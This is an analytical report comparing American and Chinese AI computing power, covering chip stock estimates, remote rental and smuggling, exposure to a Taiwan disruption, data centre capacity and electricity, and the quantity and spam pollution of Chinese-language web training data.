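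Corvino starts from the work that the chips do. Chinese chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and surveillance keep the equivalent of 237,000 H100s busy around the clock, by Corvino's estimate. Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, so this work needs 431,000 H100e. Training takes another 298 million H100-hours a year. A chip that trains for four months a year at 80% utilisation supplies 2,336 hours, which makes 128,000 more. Corvino then assumes that 20% of all Chinese chips are in use:

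(237,000 ÷ 0.55 + 298 million ÷ 2,336) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

The last step, dividing by 20%, counts some idle time twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all chips ever bought that are in use at a given moment, but the numbers in the brackets already include idle chips. An average of about 280,000 H100e are working at any moment (237,000 on inference, plus the training chips, which run for a third of the year). Dividing that by 20% gives only 1.4 million, which further weakens the apparent agreement between ChinaTalk's two estimates.

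More recent figures imply a larger total. The Institute for Progress expected remote access to provide about 24% of China's computing power by the end of 2026, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026). If that share corresponds to the institute's projection of about 1 million H100e abroad, Chinese companies would have about 4.2 million in all. Smuggled chips make up another fifth of China's computing power, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, which would be more than 800,000 H100e. The total of 4.2 million is a believable increase on Zakaria's 2.8 million, since Chinese designers alone will make about 1.1 million H100e this year.

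China's share is nonetheless falling, because the rest of the world is adding chips faster. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold in 2026, in line with Epoch AI's figure for newly sold chips, it would reach about 50 million H100e by year-end. China's 4.2 million would be about 8% of that, down from 14%.

### The estimates side by side

| Estimate | What it counts | Date | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
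| Epoch AI, from customs records | Chips located in each country, supplied since 2022 | To June 2026 | US 72%, China about 10% | Customs records don't identify chips |
| Epoch AI, by owner | Chips owned by Chinese companies | End of 2025 | Just over 5% | No smuggled chips or smaller Chinese designers |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Known clusters, by location | Spring 2025 | US 75%, China 15% | Old, with incomplete coverage |
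| ChinaTalk, from supply | Chips in China and chips rented abroad | April 2026 | 2.7–2.8 million H100e | Rough figures for rental and smuggling |
| ChinaTalk, from demand | Chips needed for Chinese companies' AI work | April 2026 | 2.8 million H100e | Depends on one guess about utilisation |
| Institute for Progress (implied total) | Chips in China and chips rented abroad | Projected for end of 2026 | About 4.2 million H100e | Made before the US restricted rental |

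The 15% share for China in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* is the hardest estimate to reconcile with the rest. It covers only clusters that the researchers could identify. The Federal Reserve treats the Chinese part of such data as a lower bound on the country's computing power, but this doesn't make 15% a lower bound on its share. If the researchers also missed many American clusters, China's true share could have been below 15% even at the time. The figure is out of date because the US has since taken a growing part of new supply, but NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* still gave China 14 to 15% in March 2026.

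Estimates of the ratio of US to Chinese computing power vary for similar reasons. Epoch AI's figures for where computing power is located give the US about seven times as much as China, while 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the ratio at roughly 16. The higher figure is close to the ratio for ownership, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle alone owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, about 14 times the share that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese companies.

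In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, an October 2026 podcast, Zakaria put US computing power at more than 30 million H100 equivalents and China's at around 1 million, a ratio of about 30 to 1. The Chinese figure covers only Chinese-designed chips in China. Zakaria added almost another million for remote access, which roughly halves the ratio, and counting Nvidia chips inside China would lower it further.

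### The other 18%

If the US has 72% and China 10%, all other countries share the remaining 18%. NDTV puts the European Union below 5%, based on the same kind of cluster data as China's 15%. That would leave more than 13% for over 160 countries. Malaysia, the Gulf states, Japan, South Korea, India and a few other wealthy countries probably hold most of it, and many countries have almost no AI chips. Companies there have to rent chips abroad or pay for access to finished models.

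Malaysia has become a major location for data centres because electricity is cheap there and undersea cables connect it well to other countries. The country's digital ministry counted 27 new data centres, 16 of them in the state of Johor. According to iG, Amazon and Oracle have each invested $6 billion in the region, and Microsoft and Google $2 billion each. Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced another $15 billion in early November. Alibaba runs six data centres in Malaysia and opened the latest on 19 November, the day the US rule on remote access took effect.

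Much of the Chinese demand for rented chips goes to Southeast Asia. The Institute for Progress estimates that the region has about three-quarters of the foreign data centres that Chinese companies use. If computing power is spread in the same way, about 750,000 H100e are counted as Southeast Asian because of their location but serve Chinese users.

The Gulf states host AI infrastructure and invest in AI projects elsewhere. NDTV names the United Arab Emirates, along with Malaysia and India, among the mid-sized countries that are becoming hubs for AI infrastructure. Unlike Malaysia, the Gulf states are vulnerable to a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that a long crisis there could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, but probably would not derail the worldwide expansion.

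Japan and South Korea matter more to the supply of AI chips than to their use. Japan supplies chipmaking machines, and South Korea supplies high-bandwidth memory. A count of installed chips doesn't capture these roles, or that of the Netherlands, the home of ASML.

### Who controls a chip

Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish activities that take place in a country from those of companies headquartered there. They divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements. Swiss companies are active in nine of these, but only one takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has four on its territory and one linked to a Vietnamese company. Liu and Turobov point out that neither kind of connection is enough to give a government control.

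A government with AI chips in its territory controls the land, the permits and the electricity supply. It can apply its own data laws, inspect the building and, in an extreme case, seize the hardware. The country also gets jobs, and Malaysia expects up to 90% of those created there to go to local workers. But the government doesn't normally decide who uses the chips, and seizing them would end deliveries of new ones.

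The company that owns the chips chooses the customers and the prices, and can cut off a user on another continent. Its home government can therefore give the company orders that affect how chips in other countries are used. Investors usually have less control. Epoch AI notes that outside investors own part of some AI data centres, but it assigns the computing power to the company that controls it.

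The US government has some control over American chips wherever they are and whoever owns them. Suppose a Malaysian company owns Nvidia chips in Johor and rents them to an AI developer in Beijing. Under the remote access rule, the US now claims the power to decide whether the rental may continue, and it can withhold future chips if the owner disobeys. The Chinese developer has the weakest position, since it has only a contract. This is a good reason not to treat China's 1 million rented H100e as equivalent to the chips inside its borders, even though the rented ones are often newer. By ChinaTalk's November estimate, rented chips are about a fifth of China's computing power but a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models.

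It is less clear how much location matters when American companies own the chips. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) expect AI infrastructure to shape the global balance of power and argue that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. On that view, an American cloud company's data centre in the Gulf is not a full substitute for one in the United States or an allied democracy, because a foreign government physically controls the site.

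### Exposure to a Taiwan disruption

Nearly all the leading-edge AI chips outside China depend on factories in Taiwan, as do many ordinary products. China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the US economy, according to an October 2026 report by Daniel Carey of Epoch AI. Carey traced chips through input-output tables to model a shock to supply from Taiwan and a decoupling of economies.

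An input-output table records how much each industry buys from every other industry. Economists use it to find chips that a buyer never sees. Suppose a carmaker spends 2 cents of every dollar of output on chips and 20 cents on electronic parts, and the maker of those parts spends 10 cents per dollar on chips. The carmaker then depends on

2 + (20 × 0.10) = 4 cents of chips per dollar of output

which is twice what its own purchases show. The full calculation continues through suppliers' suppliers. If A is the table of direct purchases per dollar of output, the total requirement is

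A + A² + A³ + …

where each further term adds one more step in the supply chain. Older tables merged chips with computers and other electronics. *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain*, an OECD paper, uses newer ones that list semiconductors separately, for many countries at once.

China's greater exposure is plausible because manufacturing, and electronics in particular, makes up more of its economy. A well-known limitation of the method is that standard input-output models assume each product needs a fixed mix of inputs, so a factory in the model that loses a tenth of its chips can't redesign its product or switch to another supplier. In practice, one missing chip can stop a whole production line, while other missing inputs are easy to replace. The 2.7 is therefore better read as a comparison of dependence than as a forecast of losses.

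Two forecasts also show larger losses for China than for the US, but the gap is smaller than in Carey's result. A confidential 2022 study for the US chip industry's trade association found that losing Taiwan's chips would cut output by 11% in the US and 16% in China, a ratio of about 1.5, according to Newsmax's *Bessent Warns of 'Economic Apocalypse' if Taiwan Lost* (2026), which relays reporting by the New York Times. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a war between the US and China over Taiwan would reduce GDP in the first year by 11% in China and 6.6% in the US, a ratio of 1.7. That scenario includes much more than a loss of chips, so the estimate is not a direct test of Carey's result.

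In AI, the US has more to lose than China from a conflict over Taiwan, though none of these figures measures that exposure. Nvidia relies on TSMC for its logic dies, whereas Huawei now gets most of its dies from SMIC. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* warns that a conflict would threaten the future of the American AI industry. New factories in the United States offer only partial protection. Their chips cost over 25% more, according to industry executives cited by Newsmax, and can be a generation behind Taiwan's best.

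The American lead would shrink slowly, though, because the chips already installed would keep working. Suppose the US has 30 million H100e and China has 3 million within its borders, roughly the position at the end of 2026. If Taiwan's output stopped for a year and Chinese designers kept making 1.1 million H100e, the US lead would fall from 10 times China's stock to about 7 times. The US would lose much more in growth, because its stock would otherwise have reached 75 million at the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year.

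## Data centre buildings and electricity

China has more than 24 gigawatts (GW) of data centre capacity, and the United States will have 56 GW by the end of 2026, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). That is about 2.3 times China's capacity, but the US has roughly ten times as much AI computing power. Each American megawatt supports about four times as much AI computing as each Chinese one, partly because American chips do more work per watt and partly because a larger share of American capacity is used for AI chips.

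### From bare land to running chips

A developer has to buy or lease land, get permits and put up the building. The site also needs a high-voltage power line and a substation whose transformers lower the voltage. Workers then install cooling equipment and backup generators, and finally the servers, with the switches and cables that link them. In a 400 MW data centre, about 90% of the electricity, or 360 MW, goes to the computers, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* Ordinary processors and storage use about 48 MW of that, which leaves 312 MW for the AI systems.

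New data centres in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China, typically take 12 to 18 months to build, compared with 18 to 24 months in the US, according to Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. Everlyn and colleagues say that Chinese builders routinely finish 100 MW facilities in under a year. Satellite images show that many take longer. At the campus that the data centre company VNET is building in the Inner Mongolian city of Ulanqab, the first buildings took roughly a year each from land clearing to operation, but a later group is on track to take about two, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*. Huawei's buildings at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, have taken about two years from the start of shell construction, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

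American builders can also be quick. A developer in New Jersey finished a 50 MW building for the cloud company Nebius in 10 or 11 months, although it had promised four. The longest American delays tend to come before construction. Getting from buying land to a finished data centre can take more than four years, according to Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. They describe a campus in New Mexico that Oracle expected to hand over in the first half of 2027. The developers planned to generate electricity on site from gas, but the state refused to let the gas pipeline cross its land, and federal regulators opened a full review. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the first power in 2029.

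Chinese developers rarely face organised opposition. They also have plenty of workers. Nearly 30,000 are working on 22 data centre projects in one Ulanqab industrial zone. One of these projects is Galaxy, a campus that the wind turbine maker Envision is building for two internet companies. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) reports that Envision delivered the first 120 MW within a year at a fifth of US costs. Galaxy doesn't need a central chiller plant because the climate is cold.

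Envision also supplies much of Galaxy's electricity from its own wind farms over a dedicated line. The first two phases need 240 MW, and the wind farms have a capacity of 420 MW, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*. Turbines in Ulanqab average 35 to 40% of their maximum output, so the farms should supply 147 to 168 MW, or 61 to 70% of what the two phases need. Batteries can cover about four hours of calm weather, but Galaxy needs another source of power for longer spells.

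Chips and servers make up most of the cost of an AI data centre, so low construction costs have a limited effect on the total. The social media company RedNote has budgeted about 15 billion yuan, excluding chips, for a 600 MW site in Ulanqab, or about 25 billion yuan per gigawatt, according to Ekonomim's *TikTok’un sahibi ByteDance’tan Çin’de dev yatırım*. The same report puts the full cost of an AI data centre at about 160 billion yuan per gigawatt, so the building and its equipment account for about a sixth.

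### Capacity in gigawatts

The 24 and 56 GW figures come from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks individual sites through permits, utility filings and satellite images. Its *Datacenter Industry Model* measures IT power, which excludes cooling. The table counts capacity by location, regardless of who owns or rents it.

| Region | Capacity in 2026 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| United States (end of year) | 56 GW | 50% |
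| China | over 24 GW | 22% |
| Rest of Asia-Pacific | about 15 GW | 14% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | about 14 GW | 13% |
| Latin America | about 2 GW | 2% |

China's figure leaves out about 20 GW of projects with delivery dates and another 30 GW that companies have only announced.

Most of China's data centre capacity stands empty or houses ordinary servers, which run websites, payments and company databases. If China has about 3 million H100-equivalents (H100e) within its borders and fits 500 of them into each megawatt, roughly as Huawei does at Horinger, all its AI chips would need about 6 GW, a quarter of the total. American data centres also hold many ordinary servers, so gigawatts are not a good measure of either country's AI computing power.

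Published totals for China's data centre electricity capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to Everlyn and colleagues. Goldman Sachs' *China’s AI Providers Expected to Invest $70 Billion in Data Centers* (2025) gives 30 GW for 2025, and Raymond's *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026* gives 32 GW for the end of 2025 and about 40 GW for 2026. Counting electricity for cooling as well as IT equipment gives a higher total, and some totals may include buildings not yet in use.

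Electricity consumption provides a check on estimates of data centre capacity. Chinese data centres used 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to Xataka's *Donde antes había vacas y patatas, hoy hay centros de datos*. That is an average of 19 GW over the year, including cooling. Capacity must have been higher, since data centres don't always run at full load. SemiAnalysis's figure is consistent with this, but estimates of only a few gigawatts are too low.

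Counting data centres is even less informative. The US had about ten times as many AI data centres as China last year, according to Stanford research cited in Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume*. This ratio matches the ratio of computing power only by chance, because a small server hall counts the same as a gigawatt campus. VNET's campus in Ulanqab will have at least 11 buildings and could be counted as one data centre or as 11. The often-quoted total of 89 data centres in Ulanqab includes sites that are only planned.

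The companies' announcements are no more reliable. Ulanqab has commitments for about 15 GW of data centre projects, according to Világgazdaság. But by the figures in Global Times' *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub*, the city's computing industry used 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, an average of just 0.5 GW. The size of a single campus can also be unclear. For Galaxy, Xataka reports more than 2 GW of planned power, while Tan and colleagues, who visited it, report up to 800 MW of IT capacity.

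### Eastern Data, Western Computing

"Eastern Data, Western Computing" is China's main programme for deciding where data centres go. In 2022, 80% of the country's computing power was in the east, where most people and companies are, while 70% of its renewable energy was in the west. The government chose eight hubs for new data centres. Eastern sites were meant to handle work that needs an almost instant response, such as guiding self-driving vehicles, and western sites to store data and train models. By mid-2024 the central government had put more than 43.5 billion yuan into the hubs, and total investment had passed 200 billion yuan, according to Asia Financial's *Subsidies And Homegrown Tech*.

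*“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, by Irene and Nick of ChinaTalk, argues that most computing never moved west. Three of the eight computing hubs surround Beijing, Shanghai and the southern cities of Guangzhou and Shenzhen, and a fourth covers the two largest cities of western China. In 2025 the leading provinces for data centres were Hebei, next to Beijing, then Guangdong and Jiangsu on the coast, with Inner Mongolia fifth. Irene and Nick say the real pattern is data centres less than an hour outside the big eastern cities.

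More than half of China's new data centre projects, however, are now in the north and north-west, according to the energy research company BloombergNEF, as reported by Inc. Russia. BloombergNEF expects those regions to hold a third of the country's working capacity by 2030. The two accounts are compatible because they describe existing and future data centres respectively. Ulanqab also fits Irene and Nick's argument better than its distance from the coast suggests, because it is about four hours' drive from Beijing and data takes less than 5 milliseconds to travel between the two cities.

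Many of the more remote sites have few customers. State media described a computing centre more than 20 kilometres outside one western city that had filled less than half its racks. Its installed servers were in use less than 30% of the time, and it cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run. By late 2024 China had nearly 150 AI computing centres in operation and almost 400 more planned or under construction. Nationally, companies used 36.8% of AI computing capacity in 2025, according to a government research institute that Xataka cites.

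China can have both idle computing centres and a shortage of AI computing because the idle capacity is often unsuitable for AI. Many sites in western China hold general-purpose servers and storage, as Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers* notes. China's data centre industry also developed by renting small amounts of space to many customers, while a large training run needs thousands of linked AI chips in one place. Local governments chose sites for their cheap land and electricity, and some sites had neither the staff to run such clusters nor nearby customers for them.

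Beijing now wants to link idle centres to the eastern cities through a national network so that customers can use them remotely. This could help with small, independent jobs, but much less with large training runs. Large projects now also need the central government's approval before construction starts.

China is reportedly planning to spend around 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on a nationwide AI computing network between 2026 and 2030. Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War* describes the plan as a draft that would require 80% of the network's chips to be Chinese. Local governments already offer lower taxes and cheaper electricity and water to data centres that use Chinese chips instead of Nvidia's, and in the eastern city of Wuhu subsidies can cover up to 30% of the cost of AI chips.

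### Capital spending

Spread evenly over five years, the 2 trillion yuan would be about $59 billion a year. China's largest internet companies already spend more than that. According to SemiAnalysis figures in World Journal's *中國資料中心容量世界第二 僅次美國*, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent about $35 billion on buildings and equipment in 2024 and more than $50 billion in 2025, and should spend about $100 billion in 2026. By the end of that year, ByteDance will have about 5.3 GW of data centre capacity in China and Alibaba 3.9 GW. ByteDance rents nearly all of its capacity, so its landlords pay for the buildings.

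According to TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026), the largest American cloud and internet companies are spending nearly $700 billion in 2026, about seven times as much as the four Chinese companies. In November 2025, Goldman Sachs forecast that the leading Chinese companies would spend more than $70 billion in 2026, or 15 to 20% of the American total. They have spent well above that forecast but have not caught up, because American spending also grew.

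The Chinese companies would find it hard to keep raising their spending this fast out of their own income. In the second quarter of 2026 Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent $20 billion, more than twice as much as a year earlier, and for the first time on record all three paid out more cash than their businesses brought in. ByteDance has taken out a $29.6 billion loan. A dollar also buys less computing power in China. Goldman Sachs estimates that Chinese chips require two to four times as much capital as imported ones for the same computing power, so a sevenfold gap in spending can produce a larger gap in computing power.

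### Electricity supply

China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the US, according to The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*. Its data centres used only 1.6% of that electricity. In the same year China added 315 GW of solar capacity and 119 GW of wind, while the US added 53 GW of large-scale generation and storage. The difference in actual output is smaller, because solar panels and wind turbines produce well below their maximum most of the time. Even so, China is adding far more electricity than its data centres can use, and it plans another 1,500 GW of generating capacity by 2030.

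Forecasts of how much electricity China's data centres will need in 2030 range from 329 billion kilowatt-hours, by BloombergNEF, to 800 billion, by the head of China's National Energy Administration. Even the higher forecast is only about 6% of the country's expected electricity use.

In some Chinese regions, connecting a data centre to the grid takes longer than building it. China's grid companies plan to invest more than 5 trillion yuan between 2026 and 2030, 40% more than in the previous five years. Water may be a harder limit in Inner Mongolia. It is scarce around the city of Ulanqab, whose government wants tighter checks on how much new projects use.

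Grid connections are a bigger problem in the US. New transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies, according to the International Energy Agency, and waiting times for critical grid components have doubled in three years. OpenAI has warned that the US cannot keep its lead in AI if the "electron gap" with China persists. Elon Musk has predicted that China will far exceed the rest of the world in computing power, partly because of its electricity.

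The queues for American grid connections make the shortage look worse than it is. In April 2026, Texas's grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 GW, nearly five times the state's record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider most of these requests speculative. They also reject a widely repeated claim that half of the American data centres due in 2026 face delay or cancellation. In the six months to June, their forecast for the large technology companies' North American data centres changed by only about 1%, and their forecast for rented ones by less than 5%. Electricity is delaying individual American projects, but it hasn't yet slowed overall growth much.

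China's cheap power is a smaller advantage than its plentiful supply. Data centres in Ulanqab pay about 0.358 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with around 0.80 in Beijing. A 400 MW site running constantly for three years uses 10.5 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost

10.5 billion × 0.358 ≈ 3.8 billion yuan

in Ulanqab and 8.4 billion in Beijing. Building and equipping the site costs about 64 billion yuan, at 160 billion per gigawatt. Electricity therefore makes up between 5 and 6% of the three-year total in Ulanqab, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 5%, and about 12% at the Beijing price.

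### Computing power per megawatt

The figures below, from Epoch AI, show how much AI computing a megawatt supports at individual sites, calculated as each site's H100e divided by its IT power. The data for Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei, in Hebei, come from *Alibaba Zhangbei*, and the data for the American site come from *OpenAI Stargate*, a survey of the data centres that OpenAI and its partners are building.

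| Site | Main chips | H100e | IT power | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 32,000 | 169 MW | 189 |
| Huawei Horinger | Ascend 910B and 910C | 81,000 | 170 MW | 476 |
| VNET Ulanqab | Ascend 910C | 123,000 | 221 MW | 557 |
| Huawei Horinger, early 2028 | Adds Ascend 950DT | 141,000 | 351 MW | 402 |
| Shackelford County, Texas, late 2028 | Not specified | 4.2 million | 2,000 MW | 2,100 |

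Horinger and Zhangbei have almost the same power supply, but Horinger has two and a half times the computing power because Zhangbei's H20 chips do arithmetic slowly. The H20 has fast memory, though, so Zhangbei is much better at running models for users than one would expect from its computing power in H100 equivalents.

The Texan site will have about five times as much computing power per megawatt as Horinger is due to have in the same year. A comparison with today's Chinese sites would be less fair, because the Texan site will use chips that are not yet installed. Horinger's projected 402 H100e per megawatt is 19% of the Texan figure, which is within the range of 10 to 30% that Goldman Sachs estimates for the computing power per watt of Chinese chips relative to imported ones.

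Horinger's computing power per megawatt is set to fall with its newest building. Epoch AI expects the building to add the equivalent of 37,000 H100 chips on 135 MW, or 274 per megawatt. It will use the newer 950DT chip, which is slower at arithmetic than the 910C but better suited to inference.

All of these ratios depend heavily on which chips Epoch AI thinks each site uses. In satellite images, blurred fan blades suggest that a cooler is running, and at Zhangbei in December 2025, snow in some of the fan openings suggested that other coolers were off. The images don't show the chips inside, so Epoch AI infers them from company statements and from which chips were available at the time. It then uses the chips' known efficiency to convert electrical power into computing power. If the VNET campus held smuggled Nvidia chips instead of Ascends, its total computing power could be much higher for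 the same electrical power.

### Spare electricity and missing chips

A data centre's computing power depends on whichever runs out first, chips or electricity:

computing power = the smaller of (number of chips × H100e per chip) and (megawatts × H100e per megawatt)

In much of the US, electricity limits computing capacity more than the supply of chips does, so more efficient chips increase capacity even if a site gets no more power. In China, the chip supply is the tighter limit, and another gigawatt of data centre buildings adds no computing capacity without chips to fill them. Goldman Sachs found in July 2026 that Chinese customers were moving into new data centres more slowly than expected, partly because both domestic and imported chips were scarce.

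To match the roughly 30 million H100e in the US using only Ascend 910Cs, China would need 63 GW of IT power at Horinger's 476 H100e per megawatt. Running at that power all year would use about 550 billion kilowatt-hours, only 5% of what China generated in 2025. But China would need about 39 million chips, which is 26 years of Huawei's production at this year's rate.

Spare electricity allows the use of chips that would be hard to justify where power is scarce. Patel and colleagues argued this in 2025, saying that China had silicon constraints but no power constraints. Each H100e at Horinger draws about 2.1 kilowatts, which costs about $960 a year at Ulanqab prices. At the efficiency of the planned Texan site, it would cost about $220 at the same prices. For a Chinese company that can't buy better chips, the extra $740 a year is small compared with the price of the chips themselves, which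 is about $26,000 for a 910C, or $34,000 per H100e.

American companies would lose much more by using such chips. A company limited to 100 MW for several years would get the equivalent of 48,000 H100s by filling its site with Ascends at Horinger's efficiency, compared with 210,000 from chips as efficient as those planned for Texas.

DeepSeek's plans show how far China's supply of power exceeds its supply of chips. The company intends to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times. That is half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, but they equal only about 81,000 H100e, the same as Horinger has today. If each chip draws as much power as Epoch AI assumes for Horinger's newest building, they would need about 280 MW. DeepSeek is reportedly developing about 1 GW in Ulanqab, so if this is the same site, the chips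 would use little more than a quarter of its power.

ByteDance has held early talks with suppliers about another 5 to 6 GW of data centre capacity in Ulanqab, roughly as much as all its present capacity in China, and hopes to take over the buildings in early 2028. Filling 5 GW with AI chips at Horinger's present efficiency would take about 2.4 million H100e, more than twice what all Chinese designers will make this year.

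## Human-made training data in China and elsewhere

China has 1.125 billion internet users, according to CNNIC's official survey, *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026). In 2025 the country produced 52 zettabytes of data (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), according to Xinhua's *China's 2025 data production hits 52.26 zettabytes* (2026). But over half of that data came from software and AI systems, and much of what Chinese people write stays inside apps that outside developers can't read. Both facts weaken the common claim, based on totals like these, that China can make up for its shortage of chips with more data.

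The open web has much less usable text for training language models in Chinese than in English. Chinese developers can also train on English text, which makes the shortage less of a problem. The Chinese government has collected huge amounts of surveillance video, which has helped Chinese companies with facial recognition but is of little use for training chatbots.

### English and Chinese on the open web

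Many training sets begin with Common Crawl, a nonprofit's free archive of web pages. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found almost nine text records in the archive mainly in English for every one mainly in Chinese. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) gives similar shares of English and Chinese pages.

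Other estimates of how much of the web is in Chinese differ. W3Techs, which surveys websites, finds that 1.3% of them use Chinese, according to The Next Web's *China’s new AI bottleneck isn’t chips* (2026). *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) gives W3Techs' figure for English. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates that the whole web has nearly as many pages in Chinese as in English.

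| What the measure counts | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Text records in Common Crawl | 45.1% | 5.2% |
| Pages in Common Crawl | 42.1% | 5.6% |
| Websites, August 2026 | 49.5% | 1.3% |
| Pages on the whole web (OBDILCI) | 20.1% | 19.0% |
| Pages on the million most visited sites (OBDILCI) | 21.8% | 2.8% |

W3Techs counts a site with one page the same as a site with millions, which probably understates the share of Chinese, because so much Chinese writing is on a few large platforms. The Common Crawl shares are the most useful for training, since they describe text that any developer can download. They still depend partly on which sites the crawler visits, and Common Crawl has asked speakers of languages other than English to send it the addresses of sites it may have missed.

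Each crawl is a small sample of the web. The February 2026 crawl has 2.1 billion pages (Common Crawl, 2026), of which about 110 million should be in Chinese. CNNIC puts the number of web pages in China at 420 billion, almost 4,000 times the number of Chinese-language pages in the crawl.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that a monthly crawl contains about 1 terabyte of Chinese text and 9 terabytes of English. A Chinese character normally takes up 3 bytes, so 1 terabyte is about 330 billion characters. If a token covers one and a half characters on average, that makes

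330 billion ÷ 1.5 ≈ 220 billion tokens

or less than 1% of the 35 trillion tokens on which Meituan trained LongCat. Developers can combine many crawls, but these overlap. Only 30% of the addresses in the February crawl were new.

### Spam and pornography in Chinese web text

Much of this text is useless. To find out how much, Zhang and colleagues took 1% of the Chinese text from each February crawl between 2021 and 2026 and trained a tokenizer on it. A tokenizer repeatedly merges the characters that most often appear side by side, so any phrase repeated often enough becomes a single token. They then looked up the tokens online and had a language model sort them into normal content and five kinds of pollution, including pornography and gambling.

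Among tokens of three or more Chinese characters, the polluted share fell from 63% in 2023 to 35% in 2024, then rose to 38% in 2025 and 80% in 2026, with pornography alone at 69%. These large swings may partly reflect which sites the crawler reached. The polluted share of all Chinese text is probably lower, because most ordinary Chinese words have one or two characters, while spam repeats long fixed phrases.

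Filtering removes most polluted tokens. Among 11 open collections of Chinese text, the share of polluted tokens ranged from 83% in OSCAR, which is close to raw web text, to 0.5% in WuDao, a curated Chinese collection. In mC4, a widely used multilingual collection, it was 25%, nearly all of it related to gambling. But a fixed list of banned words doesn't work well, because 96% of the polluted tokens appeared in only one of the 11 collections and spammers keep changing their vocabulary.

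Pollution that gets through can affect finished models, including American ones. Many of the longest Chinese tokens in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o were phrases from spam and pornography sites. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025), by some of the same researchers, found that GPT models handle such tokens badly. Its explanation is that the phrases were common in the first stage of training but rare later, so the models never learned to use them properly. In January 2026, users of OpenAI's coding tool Codex reported Chinese gambling phrases in the middle of its output.

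### Vanished pages and closed apps

Some of the Chinese web has disappeared. The number of websites in China fell from 5.3 million in 2017 to 3.9 million in 2023, according to The Star's *As China’s Internet disappears, ‘we lose parts of our collective memory’* (2024). In 2024 the blogger He Jiayan searched for pages about well-known people from the late 1990s and early 2000s, and concluded in an essay that nearly everything from the major portals of that period was gone. Censors deleted the essay, according to China Media Project.

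The Chinese web as a whole is not shrinking, however. CNNIC counted 4.38 million websites in December 2025, more than in 2023, and the number of pages has grown every year since 2021. China has mostly lost older writing, which cannot be replaced.

Closed apps are probably a bigger obstacle. Nearly all Chinese internet users go online by phone, and they spend an average of 32.5 hours a week online. Much of what they write and record goes into WeChat, which belongs to Tencent, and Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese version of TikTok. The Next Web reports that neither app shares data with outside developers. Tencent and ByteDance can use some of this data for their own models, within the limits of privacy law and their user agreements, but DeepSeek and Moonshot AI can't.

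American platforms are also partly closed. Google owns YouTube, Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and neither lets competitors freely use the data from its platforms. But more discussion takes place on open websites in English than in Chinese, and some platforms sell access. Reddit, for example, licenses its users' posts to both Google and OpenAI. In both China and the United States, platform data benefits a few large companies more than the country as a whole. It is especially useful for recommendation systems and for models that generate video.

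### Chinese developers also train on English

The Next Web argues that the shortage of Chinese text explains part of the gap between Chinese and American models. This is doubtful for general ability, because developers in Beijing can download the same English pages as developers in San Francisco. DeepSeek trained its first language model on about 2 trillion tokens of Chinese and English, and its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens in many languages, with a larger share of mathematics and code than before. It reported that V2, the model between them, was trained on about 12% more Chinese tokens than English ones. Chinese is therefore far more common in DeepSeek's training data than in Common Crawl, but English still makes up a large part.

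Ready-made datasets are also mostly in English. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, English-only datasets make up 57% of the total volume and Chinese-only datasets 1%, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*. The same paper gives Chinese a 14% share of the world's speakers. People of any nationality can download most of these datasets.

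American developers can likewise train on the open Chinese web, so the shortage of Chinese text limits how well models from any country know Chinese law, literature and daily life. In a Huanqiu article, a manager at the Chinese AI company iFlytek gave the example of traditional medicine, saying that a model needs Chinese context to reason about "dampness" or "internal heat" as a practitioner would. That is plausible, but the article gives no measurement of how much extra Chinese text improves a model.

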